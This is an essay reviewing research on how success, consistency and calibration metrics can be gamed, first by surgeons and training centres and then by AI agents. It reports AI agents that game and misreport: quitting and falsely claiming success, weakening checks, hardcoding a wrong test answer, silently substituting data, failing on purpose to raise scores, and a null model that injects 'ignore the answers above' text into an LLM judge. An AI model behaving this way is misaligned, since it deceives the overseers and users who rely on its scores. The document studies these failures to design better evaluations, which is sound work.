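In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on coronary bypass surgery, with death rates for hospitals and individual surgeons. Surgeons who avoid the sickest patients have fewer deaths. Schneider and Epstein surveyed cardiologists and cardiac surgeons in Pennsylvania for *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care* (1996). Among the surgeons, 63% said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of the cardiologists said they had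 more trouble finding a surgeon for such patients.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) relies on patient records rather than people's own accounts. It uses data from Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, to compare changes in the two states with changes elsewhere. Surgery shifted towards healthier patients, spending rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. Both states had adjusted their death rates for patients' risk, but surgeons still had a reason to avoid hard cases because they can see signs of risk that the adjustment misses.

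American job-training programmes had a similar problem. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, the government judged local training centres partly by how many trainees found jobs, and the centres had a lot of say over whom they admitted. Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond (1993), in *The Effect of Creaming on Placement Rates under the Job Training Partnership Act*, studied the programme in Tennessee, where about 71% of trainees found work. They estimated that the rate would have been about 62%, roughly nine points lower, if the centres had drawn trainees at random from everyone eligible.

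*The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) concluded that such selection caused only small gains or losses in efficiency. It also found that the short-run measures were only weakly, and sometimes perversely, related to the programme's long-run effects. A trainee who would find work easily might benefit from training about as much as one who wouldn't, in which case admitting the first wastes little. The placement rate was still a misleading measure of the training. Refusing bypass patients did harm, because some of the people surgeons avoided needed the operation. The damage from task selection depends on the value of the refused tasks, which a success rate doesn't measure.

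### Useful specialisation and honest abstention

Dranove and colleagues also found that the report cards improved the matching of patients with hospitals, which is a benefit of selection. Agents A and B could also match themselves to tasks. Suppose a client has 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and each agent can handle up to 100 tasks.

| Arrangement | Agent A's score | Agent B's score | Total value |
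|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes half of the easy and half of the hard tasks | 77.5% | 60% | 542.5 |
| Agent B declines its hard tasks and nobody does them | 77.5% | 90% | 392.5 |
| Agent B takes all the easy tasks and Agent A all the hard ones | 60% | 90% | 690 |

Agent B refuses hard tasks and scores 90% in both of the last two arrangements. Its refusal loses the client 150 units if those tasks go undone, but gains the client 147.5 if Agent A does them. Even a detailed record of Agent B's work is therefore not enough to tell useful specialisation from harmful selection. That requires knowing what happened to the tasks it turned down. The scores are misleading even when specialisation serves the client well. In the best arrangement, Agent A produces 87% of the value but has the lowest score, 60%.

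Sometimes nobody should attempt a task, because failure does damage. Suppose success is worth v, failure costs c and the agent succeeds with probability p. Attempting the task pays off on average if pv is greater than (1 − p)c, which means

p > c/(v + c).

An agent that maximizes only its success rate uses a different threshold, because a new task raises its expected average only if p is higher than its current average. If a hard task is worth 10 and the penalty for failure is 2, an agent should attempt it with any chance of success above 17%, so Agent B, with 30%, should accept. If the penalty is 30, the threshold is 75%, and even Agent A should decline. An agent trying to maintain a 90% success rate declines in both cases. Honest abstention varies with the penalty for failure, so an evaluator can test for it by holding the difficulty constant, changing the penalty and checking whether the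 refusals change.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered each language model nine coding contracts in a row, paying $1 for each success and charging $1 for each failure. They chose contracts so that each model could solve about half, which meant that accepting all of them would earn nothing on average, the same as declining all of them. A model did best by declining the contracts it would probably fail. The models saw the results of their earlier contracts before deciding on the next.

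Claude Sonnet 3.5 was soon accepting about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. The models whose profits rose most became only slightly better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, so their gain came mainly from accepting fewer tasks. Accepting fewer tasks raises profit only if a model can already tell the two apart to some degree. A model that accepts 70% of the tasks it can do and 30% of those it can't will earn 20 cents per offer and succeed at 70% of what it accepts, whereas one that declines at random will succeed at 50% and earn nothing.

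All the models were overconfident, so they accepted too many tasks. But their decisions were close to rational given their inflated estimates. This suggests that models would select tasks better if they assessed themselves more accurately, whether they aimed to avoid costly failures or to protect a record. Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models did not generally assess themselves better, though among Claude models they did. The latest models tested date from 2025, so the overconfidence may not apply to current ones.

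### Giving up early

An agent can also drop a task after accepting it, but to do this sensibly it would have to notice when an attempt is going badly. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models up to 70 tool calls for each of 500 software tasks and asked them to re-estimate their chance of success after every call. Only four predicted success significantly better after submitting an answer than at the start. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

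A 2026 experiment suggests that a model may quit a task because of a number it has read, without estimating the work. The experimenters gave Qwen-3-Coder-30B, an openly available coding model, a small software package containing type errors, which are places where the code's annotations about its data are missing or inconsistent. The model had to install a check that blocks any commit (saved change) while type errors remain, then fix the errors and commit its work. They varied only the number of errors, with 100 runs for each number.

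| Errors in the package | Runs that quit without committing | Quitting runs that edited no code | Median steps before quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 1 | 56 |
| 51 | 64 | 50 | 20 |
| 258 | 76 | 71 | 17 |

With 10 errors, the model usually tried before giving up, but with 258 it usually gave up without changing the code. In one such run, it installed the check, saw it block the commit and reported that everything was working as intended. Cheating did not detectably increase with the number of errors, but 100 runs per condition could reveal only a change of at least about 19 percentage points.

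Leaving abandoned runs out of the record distorts a score. With 10 errors, 40 of the 100 runs ended in a commit. Of those, 25 got around the check and 15 were honest. Counting only finished runs would give an honest success rate of 38% (15 of 40), although the model succeeded honestly in 15% of all its runs.

The grading rule strongly affected whether the model tried. In further runs with 258 errors, the experimenters added a few sentences about grading to the instructions. When they told the model that only a complete fix would earn credit, 1 run in 100 began repairs and checked them. When they promised credit in proportion to the errors fixed, 41 did. No run finished the job under either rule, and 12 in each group cheated. The experimenters never awarded any credit, so the wording alone made the difference. The likely reason is that, under an all-or-nothing rule, an agent can expect no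 credit for working on a task that looks impossible. Partial credit also has weaknesses. For example, one run counted as 99.6% complete while a syntax error still blocked its commit.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, took a different shortcut on a similar task with 258 errors. In 69 of 100 runs it left the errors in place, usually by writing a check that examined only the files in the current commit. It accepted the whole task but quietly reduced it to an easy part. The model did this less often when the instructions said the check would be reviewed, and naming a senior engineer as the reviewer reduced it more than naming a simple pattern-matching script. So this model's use of the shortcut depended partly on what a grader seemed likely to notice.

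Aversion to work can't be the whole explanation. In a separate task, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash often kept trying to speed up a program after receiving a message that the project was cancelled and no further work was needed. In a third task, one test wrongly required that 7 not be prime. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated by writing the false answer into its code, and did so more often under all-or-nothing credit, the same kind of rule that had discouraged Qwen from starting, than under proportional credit.

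### Choosing one's own benchmark

Some agents choose the tests others will use to judge their work. AI scientist systems do this as part of their work, which is to use language models to propose a research idea, run the experiments and write the paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether two such systems favour easy benchmarks.

Luo and colleagues first had to remove every other reason to prefer one benchmark to another, such as fame. They invented a task in which a method must work out a hidden rule that accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes. From it they built 20 datasets of the same size, each harder than the one before because it had a more complex rule, more kinds of symbol or longer strings. They hid the difficulty levels, replaced the names with random five-letter codes and shuffled the list for each run. The system had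 to pick four datasets for evaluating its own method. In one condition it saw only the codes. In the other it also saw a reference score for each dataset, the best result so far, which was higher for easier datasets.

The table gives the choices of The AI Scientist v2. With five levels of difficulty, choosing at random would put 20% in each.

| Difficulty | Without reference scores | With reference scores | Change in percentage points |
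|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18.0% | 47.1% | +29.1 |
| Moderate | 17.9% | 16.4% | −1.5 |
| Standard | 22.6% | 11.5% | −11.1 |
| Hard | 18.2% | 9.0% | −9.2 |
| Extreme | 23.3% | 15.9% | −7.4 |

The choices are statistically indistinguishable from random without reference scores, but very far from random with them. This shift could noticeably raise a published result. If a method's accuracy were 95% on easy datasets and fell ten points with each level of difficulty, down to 55%, the change in the mix of datasets would raise its average from 73.9% to 81.9%.

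Agent Laboratory, the other system, showed no preference for easy datasets. Among runs that made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of those with reference scores and 79.6% of those without. Luo and colleagues had shuffled the list, so this habit did not favour any level of difficulty. If a real list began with the easiest benchmarks, the same habit would produce a record full of easy tasks, even without a preference for them.

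The experiment is good evidence that the visible scores changed which datasets The AI Scientist v2 chose, since the two conditions were otherwise alike. It is much weaker evidence about why. A system trying to look good would probably choose datasets with high reference scores, but a system that treated a high score as a sign of a well-made, established benchmark might choose them too. These easy datasets would be a poor choice for a system trying to show progress over earlier work, because where the best result so far is 95%, a new method can beat it by at most five points. The 18.0% doesn't show restraint either, because a system that sees only random codes can't pick out the easy datasets even if it would otherwise favor them.

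The evidence is also limited. Of the 1,000 ideas The AI Scientist v2 produced in each condition, only 308 named a benchmark when the system had no reference scores, and 350 did when it had them. Luo and colleagues didn't run the experiments the ideas described, so no score rose. They did show that a system can move towards easy benchmarks when it is free to choose and can see which ones are easy. A developer can prevent this by fixing the benchmarks in advance.

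The same systems can also select which results to report after the work is done. Luo and colleagues took five candidate studies and swapped their test results so that the better a candidate's training and validation results, the worse its test result. Both systems' internal selection mechanisms favoured candidates with strong test results even when the other results were weak, which can inflate the reported score.

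### Creating one's own tasks

An agent that writes its own tasks has the most control over its record. Luo and colleagues found this by accident in a test for leaked data. They corrupted 20% or 30% of the labels, so no honest method should score much above 80% or 70%. One run of Agent Laboratory reported 71% against a limit of 70%, and its code had used only part of the dataset. In another run, Agent Laboratory created a synthetic dataset; the reason given in its log was faster training or prototyping. The AI Scientist v2 cut down the data or invented its own in five runs. One point above the limit may be luck, but neither of Agent Laboratory's papers mentioned the change of data, so a reader would not know which tasks the score described.

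In self-play training, one model, the proposer, is supposed to write problems for another, the solver. Training updates both, and sometimes a single model plays both roles. If designers rewarded the proposer for the solver's success, the proposer's best strategy would be to write problems that the solver always gets right. The solver would learn nothing from these, because common training methods compare each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same problem, and if all of them succeed there is no difference to reinforce. Problems that the solver never gets right are useless for the same reason. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, lists drift towards trivial or unsolvable tasks among the failures of self-generated training.

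Designers therefore reward the proposer for proposing difficult tasks. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives no reward for a task that the solver always or never solves, and otherwise a reward of 1 minus the solver's success rate. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) starts from a score of 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, where s is the success rate. The table compares these rewards with two simpler ones, for a solver that makes eight attempts.

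| Reward to the proposer | 0 of 8 solved | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver's success rate | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Solver's failure rate | 1 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| *Skill Self-Play*, starting score | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

Rewarding the failure rate replaces one bad incentive with another, because impossible tasks then earn the most. *Self-Play Meets Skill Evolution* (2026) reports that this destabilises training, and uses a bell-shaped reward with a penalty at both ends. Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the highest reward to a task that the solver almost never gets right, although they say that it rewards moderately difficult tasks most.

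Even the score that peaks at one half can be gamed. A proposer could ask for the result of a coin toss and earn the maximum score because the solver would be right half the time, but neither would learn anything. *Skill Self-Play* describes proposers producing ill-posed or unsolvable tasks to create artificial difficulty, and its method rewards only tasks that pass a quality filter.

Rewarding intermediate difficulty seems to help. *Tool-R0* (2026) trained a small model to use software tools on tasks written by a second copy of the model. The second copy earned the highest difficulty reward for tasks that the first solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The first copy averaged 47.8% on five benchmarks, and 43.5% when the researchers removed that reward. In *EVE* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, removing a reward for diverse tasks lowered the average result from 70.5 to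 69.4. Removing the difficulty reward as well lowered it to 68.6. *EVE* attributes the second drop to tasks that were "either trivially easy or excessively hard", but doesn't report how many there were of each. Neither experiment directly shows that the model writing the tasks came to favour easy ones.

In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) measured the difficulty of generated tasks by running the solver on them. They counted a task as useful if the solver succeeded in one, two or three of eight attempts. After they trained the generator for difficulty, the share of its coding tasks that met this standard rose from 10.1% to 20.0% for a solver with 3 billion parameters, and from 5.3% to 12.6% for one with 7 billion.

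Wolf and colleagues rewarded the generator with a small classifier's prediction of difficulty to avoid running the solver at every training step. This prediction was another proxy score, and the generator's tasks clustered around a single topic. Rewarding it with the lowest of several classifiers' predictions reduced the problem.

The best-documented drift is toward harder tasks, not easier ones. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models to prove theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The proposer, which wrote practice problems for the solver, earned nothing for unsolvable problems or for the easiest 30% of a batch, and earned more for harder problems among the rest. Over a long run, it learned to write long, convoluted statements. More than 80% of them ended in a chain of alternatives joined by "or", and they didn't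 help the solver prove the target theorems. Bailey and colleagues then multiplied the reward by a second model's rating of each problem's clarity and relevance to an unsolved theorem. The share of such statements stayed close to that in the original problems, and after 200 rounds a 7-billion-parameter model had solved more theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each.

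The choice of which tasks enter training can matter more than how the reward treats them. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the output of Python programs that it had written itself. A filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy rose from 14% to between 67% and 71%. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward they tried, including one based on the program's true output, because the model had filled the training data with programs whose output was unpredictable, for example because it depended on random ordering. When they repeated the experiment in a simple language where every program has exactly one result, accuracy held roughly steady without the filter as long as the reward was based on the true output. So the filter matters most when the model can write ambiguous tasks.

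Success rates are also only a rough measure of a task's value. *CompassPlay* (2026) points out that two tasks with the same success rate can exercise different skills. It rewards the proposer for tasks that push the solver in the same direction as a fixed set of outside problems. *D²Evo* (2026) also uses problems the proposer didn't write to constrain its tasks, giving it real problems of medium difficulty as models.

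All of these methods need a reliable way to decide whether the solver succeeded, which exists for code and formal mathematics but usually not for essays or advice. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) argues that where success is hard to verify, a proposer tends to favour tidy, familiar tasks and neglect rare, demanding ones, such as those that depend on a subtle metaphor. Without a trustworthy success rate, the designers have difficulty telling that the tasks have become too easy.

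## Raising a score by keeping output predictable

An agent that can't choose its tasks can still make its results on them more predictable. People who rely on agents value predictability, so evaluators measure consistency and calibration. An agent can do well on both by failing consistently and reporting low confidence.

### Consistent failure

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure outcome consistency by running each task several times. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². A task scores 0 if half of its attempts succeed, and 1 if they all succeed or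 all fail.

Agent A succeeds in 60% of its attempts at hard tasks, so its consistency on them is 0.04. Agent B fails more often, so its consistency is higher, at 0.16. An evaluator might average success and consistency with equal weight.

| Behaviour on hard tasks | Success | Consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Agent B | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Agent A, always failing | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
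| Agent A, repeating its first answer | 0.60 | 1 | 0.80 |

Agent A could raise its score from 0.32 to 0.50 by failing every hard task on purpose. With equal weights, trying scores higher than certain failure only if the chance of success, p, is above 0.75. Below 0.375, the score falls as the agent gets better. Giving consistency a weight of one fifth or less removes this incentive, because the score then never falls as p rises. Multiplying success rate and consistency instead of averaging them would also remove it, because certain failure would score zero.

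Repeating an answer raises the score more, and it doesn't lower the success rate. If Agent A stores its first answer to each task and repeats it on every later attempt, it always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails on the other 40%. Its consistency is then perfect, but a customer with a new task still has a 40% chance of getting a failure.

The trick works only if the agent remembers earlier attempts, and some tests allow that. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent asked to write a program for CoreWars, a game in which programs fight each other inside a simulated computer. The test ran 100 rounds against the same opponent without clearing the program's memory. The agent noticed this and wrote a program that tried two prepared strategies, counted the wins and kept using the better one. Clearing memory between attempts would have prevented both tricks.

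Rabanser and colleagues report accuracy next to reliability instead of averaging the two, to prevent the misleading reading, and they warn that developers could game the metrics. They also argue that consistent failure is useful information. If an agent always fails at the same 40% of tasks, its users can keep those tasks away from it, whereas random failures give them no pattern to act on. This argument holds if users can recognise the bad tasks in advance.

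Outcome consistency is one of their twelve measures, which cover four dimensions:

- consistency of outcomes, of the actions taken and of the resources used
- robustness to tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions
- predictability, meaning how well the agent's confidence indicates its results
- safety, meaning how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm that does

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety stays separate because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

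Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task in two benchmarks five times. The first was GAIA, with 165 questions that require web searches and work with files, and the second was a set of 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, and outcome consistency was low for every model.

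Some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions, probably because they failed them every time. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. A simpler explanation is the formula, which lowers a model's consistency score when its success rate rises from 30% to 60%, even if nothing else changes.

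Measuring consistency over five attempts also overstates it for an erratic agent, because the attempts sometimes agree by luck. If the agent's true success rate is 60%, its measured consistency averages 0.23, while its true consistency is 0.04. Evaluators should therefore compare consistency scores only if they come from the same number of attempts.

### Training on agreement

Agreement can also serve as a training reward. When a language model answers the same maths problem many times, its most common answer is right more often than a single answer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used this to train a model without the correct answers. The 7-billion-parameter model answered each problem 32 times, and each answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common one and 0 otherwise.

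This reward reinforces the answer the model already gives most often. If the model gives the right answer 60% of the time, training pushes that share towards 100%, but if it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, training pushes it towards always giving that wrong answer.

When the model was trained on about 17,400 competition problems, its accuracy on separate tests at first rose about as fast as it did when training used the correct answers as labels. Accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped to its maximum. By then the model was producing almost random text followed by the same final answer, nearly regardless of the problem. This maximizes the reward because a model that gives one answer to everything always agrees with itself.

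Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small labelled set, and labelling 1% of the problems was enough. They took the majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed, so the model in training could not shift its own target. They also trained only on the easiest third of the problems, where the majority is more often right. Each remedy prevented the collapse for the length of their runs, but only the labelled set provides direct evidence that the answers are still correct.

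Another approach is to reward variety. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculate how much exploration is needed to keep a model from settling on one answer to a given problem, where "exploration" means any part of the training objective that keeps the answers varied. Only collapsed behaviour is stable when exploration is too weak, and only varied behaviour is stable when it is strong enough. In between, the outcome depends on how concentrated the answers were at the start. In their simplest model, with n possible answers, the boundaries lie at strengths of 1/n and n/(4(n − 1)), which are 0.10 and 0.28 for ten answers.

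One common form of exploration is a bonus for rare answers, equal to a coefficient c times −log of the answer's share of the group. Suppose the model gives eight answers, seven of them identical. Each of the seven earns 1 for being in the majority, plus a bonus of c·log(8/7). The odd answer gets a bonus of c·log 8, which is larger by c·log 7, or about 1.95c. The bonus therefore outweighs the majority reward once c is above a threshold of 1/1.95, or about 0.51.

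Hwang and Hwang tested this prediction with a small model and 128 maths problems. They chose the problems so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong for half of them. They left out problems on which it was nearly unanimous from the start. Without the bonus, the model settled on one answer for 66% to 79% of the remaining problems it still reliably answered. With c = 0.6, it did so for at most 2%. The same coefficient failed when they added the bonus after a standard step that divides rewards by their spread within the group. The spread is small near collapse, so dividing by it enlarges the majority reward, and the bonus has to be larger too.

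Whether the bonus helped depends on the measure of success. A single answer was right 48.1% of the time without the bonus and 36.5% with it, compared with 35.4% before training. But at least one of 32 answers was right on 56.1% of problems without the bonus and 71.0% with it. A score based on single answers would rank the collapsed model, trained without the bonus, first, and adding a consistency term would increase its lead.

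When a separate model picked the best of 32 answers, the untrained model's accuracy was 60.3%. Training on agreement reduced it to 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without, so it made the model worse for users who can select among answers. Exploration that treats all answers alike also can't correct a wrong majority. Correcting it requires outside evidence, such as a verifier that rejects wrong answers.

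Training a model to be more consistent with itself can reinforce bad habits as well as wrong answers. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained openly available models to misbehave in specific ways, then applied seven consistency methods to them. One of the habits was sycophancy, such as agreeing with a user who wrongly says that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8. The methods reduced reward hacking in 63% of runs but reduced sycophancy in only 25%, and usually increased it. The most extreme case was a method that makes a model's internal activity the same with and without a misleading cue in the prompt. It cut reward hacking by 55 percentage points on average and raised sycophancy by 19.

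Africa and Mani suggest that agreement strengthens stable habits and weakens erratic ones. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, whereas the reward hacks varied widely. Training a model on its own single answers, with no selection among them, also reduced reward hacking, so agreement isn't the whole explanation. It didn't increase sycophancy, which suggests that selecting and revising answers caused that increase. Sycophancy rose by about 20 points in Llama base models but hardly changed in the versions already trained to follow instructions. The models were deliberately trained to have these bad habits for the experiment, so habits that arise naturally may respond differently.

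### Constant answers

The most predictable agent gives the same output for every task. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested such an agent, which they called a null model, on three benchmarks where a language model judges the answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares each answer with one from a reference model, the null model won 86.5% of comparisons after a correction for length, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the best verified models scored 82.6 and 8.96.

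Fixed texts that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons, so giving the same output every time was not enough to win. The successful text imitated the form that the judge had to read. It told the judge to ignore the answers above and supplied a fake comparison with an instruction to output nothing and two empty answers. When the two answers were identical, the judge tended to pick the one listed first, which carried the null model's label. This text won 76.8% of comparisons. Adding a string of characters found by automated search raised the figure to 86.5%, and the search never used the benchmark's own questions.

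The judge was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so these figures can't show how well the trick would work on a current judge. Many agent benchmarks have replaced the judge with a check of the result, such as whether a program passes its tests or a database ends in the right state. A fake comparison doesn't help an agent pass these checks, but an agent can sometimes pass them by doing nothing.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent returning only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench, more than the 35% passed by an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct result is an unchanged database. The empty agent passes these tasks without looking up the ticket or knowing the rules.

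The problem varies between sets of tasks. According to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), doing nothing passes only 5 of the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench. Checks of written output can also fail. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* reports an agent that read a book chapter, stopped without writing the summary and got full credit. The score was wrong even though nothing suggests that the agent was trying to cheat.

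Evaluators can catch these faults with little effort by running a do-nothing agent before any real one. For tasks where refusal is correct, they can also check that the agent looked up the relevant rule and told the customer why it refused.

### Calibrated but uninformative confidence

An agent can also make its confidence predictable. To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues ask the agent after each task how confident it is, sort these confidence ratings into bins, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the actual success rate. The score is 1 minus the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size.

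Suppose Agent A succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and takes an even mix of the two, so that it succeeds 77.5% of the time overall. If it states 77.5% confidence after every task, it is perfectly calibrated. It is also perfectly calibrated if it states 95% after easy tasks and 60% after hard ones, but only this second policy helps a user decide which results to check.

Agent A may even benefit from withholding the difference. A client who accepts results only when confidence is at least 70% would accept just the easy ones under the informative policy, but all of them under the constant one. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) analyses this kind of situation, in which a forecaster wants to influence someone who trusts it only while it passes a calibration test. Both truthful and coarse forecasts pass, so the forecaster can choose whichever are more persuasive.

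Small tests favour the constant answer further. With 13 easy and 13 hard tasks, luck alone would lower the informative policy's measured calibration to about 0.92 on average, and the constant policy's to about 0.94. The constant policy loses less because all 26 of its results go in one bin, where good and bad luck cancel out better.

Among the 15 models, recent ones were noticeably better calibrated, but on GAIA they were no better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse. Rabanser and colleagues describe the models as better at estimating their overall success rate but no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. This would be expected if the models learned to state a confidence close to their average success rate, though it isn't evidence that they do so to raise a score.

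A forecaster doesn't even need to know its average in advance. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster with no knowledge of what produces the events can pass a calibration test in the long run. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) restates their definition. After T forecasts, the calibration error is

C = Σ (n(p)/T) · |ρ(p) − p|.

The sum covers every forecast p the forecaster has used. Here, n(p) is the number of times it used p, and ρ(p) is the fraction of those times that the event happened. The theorem guarantees that some forecasting procedure makes C approach zero for any sequence of events, even if an adversary chooses each event after seeing all the earlier forecasts.

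The forecasting procedure has to include some randomness. *U-Calibration* (2023) explains that an adversary who can predict the next forecast can make the event happen when the forecast is below 50% and prevent it otherwise, so that every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points.

In one method, which Foster published in 1999, the forecaster picks at random between two neighbouring forecasts, one that has been too low and one that has been too high. Suppose the event has happened on 64% of the days with a forecast of 60%, and on 66% of the days with a forecast of 70%. If the event happens today, the record for 70% improves if the forecaster picked 70%, and the record for 60% worsens if it picked 60%. If the event doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. The forecaster sets the probability of picking each forecast so that the errors balance. The adversary can't know which one the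 forecaster will pick, so it can't reliably worsen the record by choosing whether the event happens. Over time the error shrinks to about the distance between neighbouring forecasts, which the forecaster can make as small as it likes.

Stricter tests don't necessarily help. Lehrer's *Any Inspection Rule is Manipulable* (2001) and *Calibration with Many Checking Rules* (2003), by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra, extend the result to long lists of checks, such as calibration on even-numbered days only. Sandroni's *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (2003) shows that if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is almost certain to pass a test of fixed length, a forecaster who knows only the test can pass it with the same near-certainty. Tests that compare forecasters are harder to manipulate. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008) shows that a test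 of two forecasters on the same events can identify which one knows the true probabilities, provided that one of them does.

These theorems apply only partly to AI agents. They require the forecaster to learn each result before making the next forecast, and most benchmarks don't reveal results as they go. The guarantee may also hold only over a very long record. Vovk remarks in *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* that almost all known calibration results concern only the limit of an infinite sequence, and derives explicit bounds for finite ones.

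Finer calibration checks can also make an ignorant forecaster useful. If an evaluator tests calibration separately on easy and hard tasks, Agent A fails both checks by always stating 77.5%. To pass, it has to state about 95% on the easy tasks and 60% on the hard ones. *Predictions as statements and decisions* describes how a forecaster can pass such checks for any features it can observe. Agent A may learn the two rates from its past results without understanding why some tasks are hard, but a client can still act on them.

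### Discrimination, proper scoring and repeated success

The constant forecast scores only 0.5 on discrimination, the same as guessing. Discrimination is the probability that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Agent A gets 0.75 if it states 95% on easy tasks and 60% on hard ones. It would also get 0.75 if it stated 20% and 10%, because discrimination depends only on the order of the confidence levels. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, therefore want both calibration and discrimination wherever a confidence threshold decides whether an agent acts or asks for help.

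A proper scoring rule tests both at once and gives an agent its best expected score for stating its true belief. The Brier score, a common example, is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is p, the expected value is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when c = p. In *Calibeating* (2022), Foster and Hart recommend judging forecasters by this score rather than by calibration, which anyone can achieve. Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1, so that higher is better, and use the result as their entire predictability score.

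Honest reporting removes the first part of the expected value, but p(1 − p) remains, and an agent can reduce it by making its results more certain. Certain failure reduces it as much as certain success. For an agent that reports its true chance of success on a task, 1 minus the expected Brier score equals 0.75 + 0.25(2p − 1)², which is outcome consistency on a different scale. A proper scoring rule thus rewards honesty about results the agent doesn't control, but an agent can make failure certain by not trying.

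An alternative is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, which Pan and colleagues use as one measure of consistency. If attempts are independent, this chance is pᵏ. It rises with p and is zero for an agent that always fails. The table compares three policies for Agent A on an even mix of tasks. In the third, the agent deliberately fails every hard task and honestly states 0% confidence on each one.

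| | Informative confidence | Constant confidence | Deliberate failure on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 77.5% | 77.5% | 47.5% |
| Average value per task | 3.48 | 3.48 | 0.48 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Calibration | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Discrimination | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 1 minus the Brier score | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Chance that all four attempts succeed | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

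Deliberate failure eliminates 86% of the value but raises consistency, discrimination and the Brier-based score. Only the success rate and the all-attempts measure fall, the latter only slightly because Agent A's hard tasks contributed little to it. The chance of four successes in a row is 81% on an easy task and 13% on a hard one.

Larger values of k make this worse. With k = 8, raising the success rate on a task from 60% to 70% adds only 4 points to the measure, but raising it from 90% to 95% adds 23. Training on this measure would direct most effort towards tasks the agent already does well. An evaluator who wants better work on hard tasks should keep k small or also report the plain success rate.

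An agent can also game the all-attempts measure with constant output. The empty agent that passes 38% of the airline tasks passes the same 38% for any k. For k = 4, an agent that averages 35% would score between 1.5%, if its successes are spread evenly across tasks, and 35%, if they always fall on the same tasks. Requiring repeated success can therefore widen the empty agent's lead.

The empty agent would also do well on the overall reliability score. Its consistency is 1 because its behaviour never varies, and its robustness is 1 because tool faults and reworded instructions don't affect it. If it always states 38% confidence, its predictability is 1 − 0.38 × 0.62, or 0.76. The average of these three scores is 0.92, so accuracy has to appear next to reliability, and the do-nothing test should come before either.

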